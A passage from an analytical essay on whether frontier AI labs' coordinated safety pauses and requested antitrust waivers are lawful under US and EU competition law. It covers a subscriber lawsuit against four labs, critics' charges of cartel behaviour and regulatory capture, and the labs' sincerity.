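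The labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce these risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop them. A Just Security article argues that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely, though it was written by people who advised the bill's sponsors. Requiring that risk reduction be the only purpose may also deter honest labs, because a pause that reduces risk could easily help some of them commercially.

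### The same agreements under EU law

EU law would probably treat the four agreements much as US law does. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically names agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which nearly describes a joint limit on the pace of development.

In principle, however, companies can defend any agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Labs might meet these conditions with shared tests, but they would struggle to show that an agreement to slow development promotes progress.

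A separate EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements, which would help labs do safety research together. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the exemption does not generally cover agreements to limit output. A US waiver would not change these EU rules, so labs that sell in Europe would need to comply with both US and EU antitrust law.

### What Amodei asked for

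Amodei raised the antitrust problem in his September essay. He wanted the US government to mediate between the labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This request was narrower than his plan, because permission to talk about safety would not necessarily allow companies to agree on limits. Amodei also wrote, however, that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

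OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, wrote that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. He compared this to cooperation between airlines, which is a precedent for sharing safety information but not for competitors agreeing to reduce output.

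The request may have grown later. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

### Objections from competitors, officials and both political sides

Aidan Gomez of Cohere was among the first to object. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for AI, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He was essentially accusing the labs of wanting to form a cartel, a word The American Conservative used in the title of its article on Amodei.

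Ferguson was just as hostile. Speaking personally, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. In remarks quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", arguing that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing companies work together.

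The Justice Department was more open to discussion. In April its acting antitrust chief said he would consider "creative solutions" for AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September his successor, Stanley Woodward, said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern but said none had asked, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports. The labs' public complaints about legal uncertainty would be more convincing if they had asked for a meeting sooner.

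Members of Congress also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. But the idea had some support in Congress, since the bipartisan bill would protect some joint delays.

The critics came from both left and right. Lina Khan, who headed the FTC under President Biden, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said companies did not need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law already allowed it. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the left-leaning Washington Monthly. On the right, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, later described Amodei's legislative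 plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

### Supervised talks and other middle positions

Many people who oppose an exemption still want the labs to cooperate on safety. The most common view among experts questioned by the Chamber, a business lobby, was that Congress should not create an exemption but that agency guidance would help. The Chamber does not say how many experts answered, so this is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is. Miller similarly argues that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

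Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed that the government supervise cooperation on safety. Companies and civil society would develop safety standards together, and public authorities would make sure that companies complied. The standards could not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition. This arrangement would suit shared tests and perhaps a release standard, but not pacing, which is meant to affect what companies produce.

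Supervision would make it harder for labs to use safety meetings to discuss prices or divide customers, but it would not make an illegal agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and tolerated it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The same reasoning could apply to agreements that labs reach at the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord, unless a statute protects them.

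### The lawsuit against the labs

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

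The Sherman Act case relies only on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. If this argument succeeds, it would discourage labs from openly asking what the law allows.

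The plaintiffs' main legal argument closely follows *Professional Engineers*. They write that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not deny that AI development needs to slow down, but they object to the companies arranging a slowdown privately.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Musk replied with only three words, Hassabis said that details needed work, and none of the companies publicly committed to a particular limit. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss, even though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models that autumn. Still, the lawsuit supports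 Felstead's warning that sympathetic federal agencies cannot remove the risk.

### The request in early December

Amodei's request had produced no legal protection by early December. Eleven weeks after his essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", which made help from the White House unlikely.

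Amodei later turned to legislation, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem. It would also make the word "cartel" less accurate, since a regulator would enforce the limits. But it would not address Sacks's objection, which is to the rules themselves.

### Is coordination illegal?

Critics often treat three claims as one: that coordination is illegal, that it would harm smaller firms, and that its advocates are insincere. The evidence for each is different.

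The charge of illegality is wrong as a general claim. Woodward, Kanter and most of the Chamber's experts think existing law can accommodate genuine safety cooperation, and the labs have exchanged tests and warnings without any known government challenge. The charge is much stronger against a private agreement to limit the pace of development. No court has ruled on such an agreement, but the precedents on restricting output and on safety as a defence both count against it. The officials who say the labs need no exemption have mostly been talking about safety cooperation in general, so labs that want to slow down together can't rely much on those assurances.

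### Would it harm smaller firms?

Sacks argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of regulation while companies that make many small, specialised models cannot. A $10 million annual audit would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% at one that earns $50 million. However, this is an argument against badly targeted regulation, not against a waiver, and Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. Its effect on small firms would depend on how Congress defined the frontier and whether the definition expanded later.

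A consortium could also harm outsiders by denying them useful information or technology. The best evidence of this is the complaints about Project Glasswing, though the harm may have been temporary because Anthropic later widened access. Investments between the companies add to the concern. For example, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so some of the firms that would cooperate on safety already have a stake in each other's profits.

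A limit on pace could also help smaller firms catch up if it stopped only the leaders. The bipartisan bill would protect small developers that want to cooperate, which are the least able to afford legal advice. Harm to smaller firms is plausible but depends mainly on who can join, who sets the thresholds and whether the limits apply to everyone. Nobody has yet measured this harm for AI safety agreements.

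### Are its advocates insincere?

Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Koenig's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, since the leading labs would benefit from rules that kept competitors out. Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake, since a reputation for safety may attract investors and customers. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei published his sequel 11 days later.

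But a motive is not evidence of deceit, and Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It delayed its next training run, moved staff to safety work and gave METR considerable access to its systems. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have less reason to do these things before its rivals had to. The delay is weaker evidence than it first appears, because smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost progress. Even the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

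The evidence of sincerity is better for Anthropic than for the other labs, most of which have endorsed pacing but given up less for it. Anthropic's next training run, due to begin in January, may provide more evidence, because Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by then. Sincerity would not decide the legal question, since the engineers in 1978 could have sincerely believed that price competition was dangerous and still have lost.
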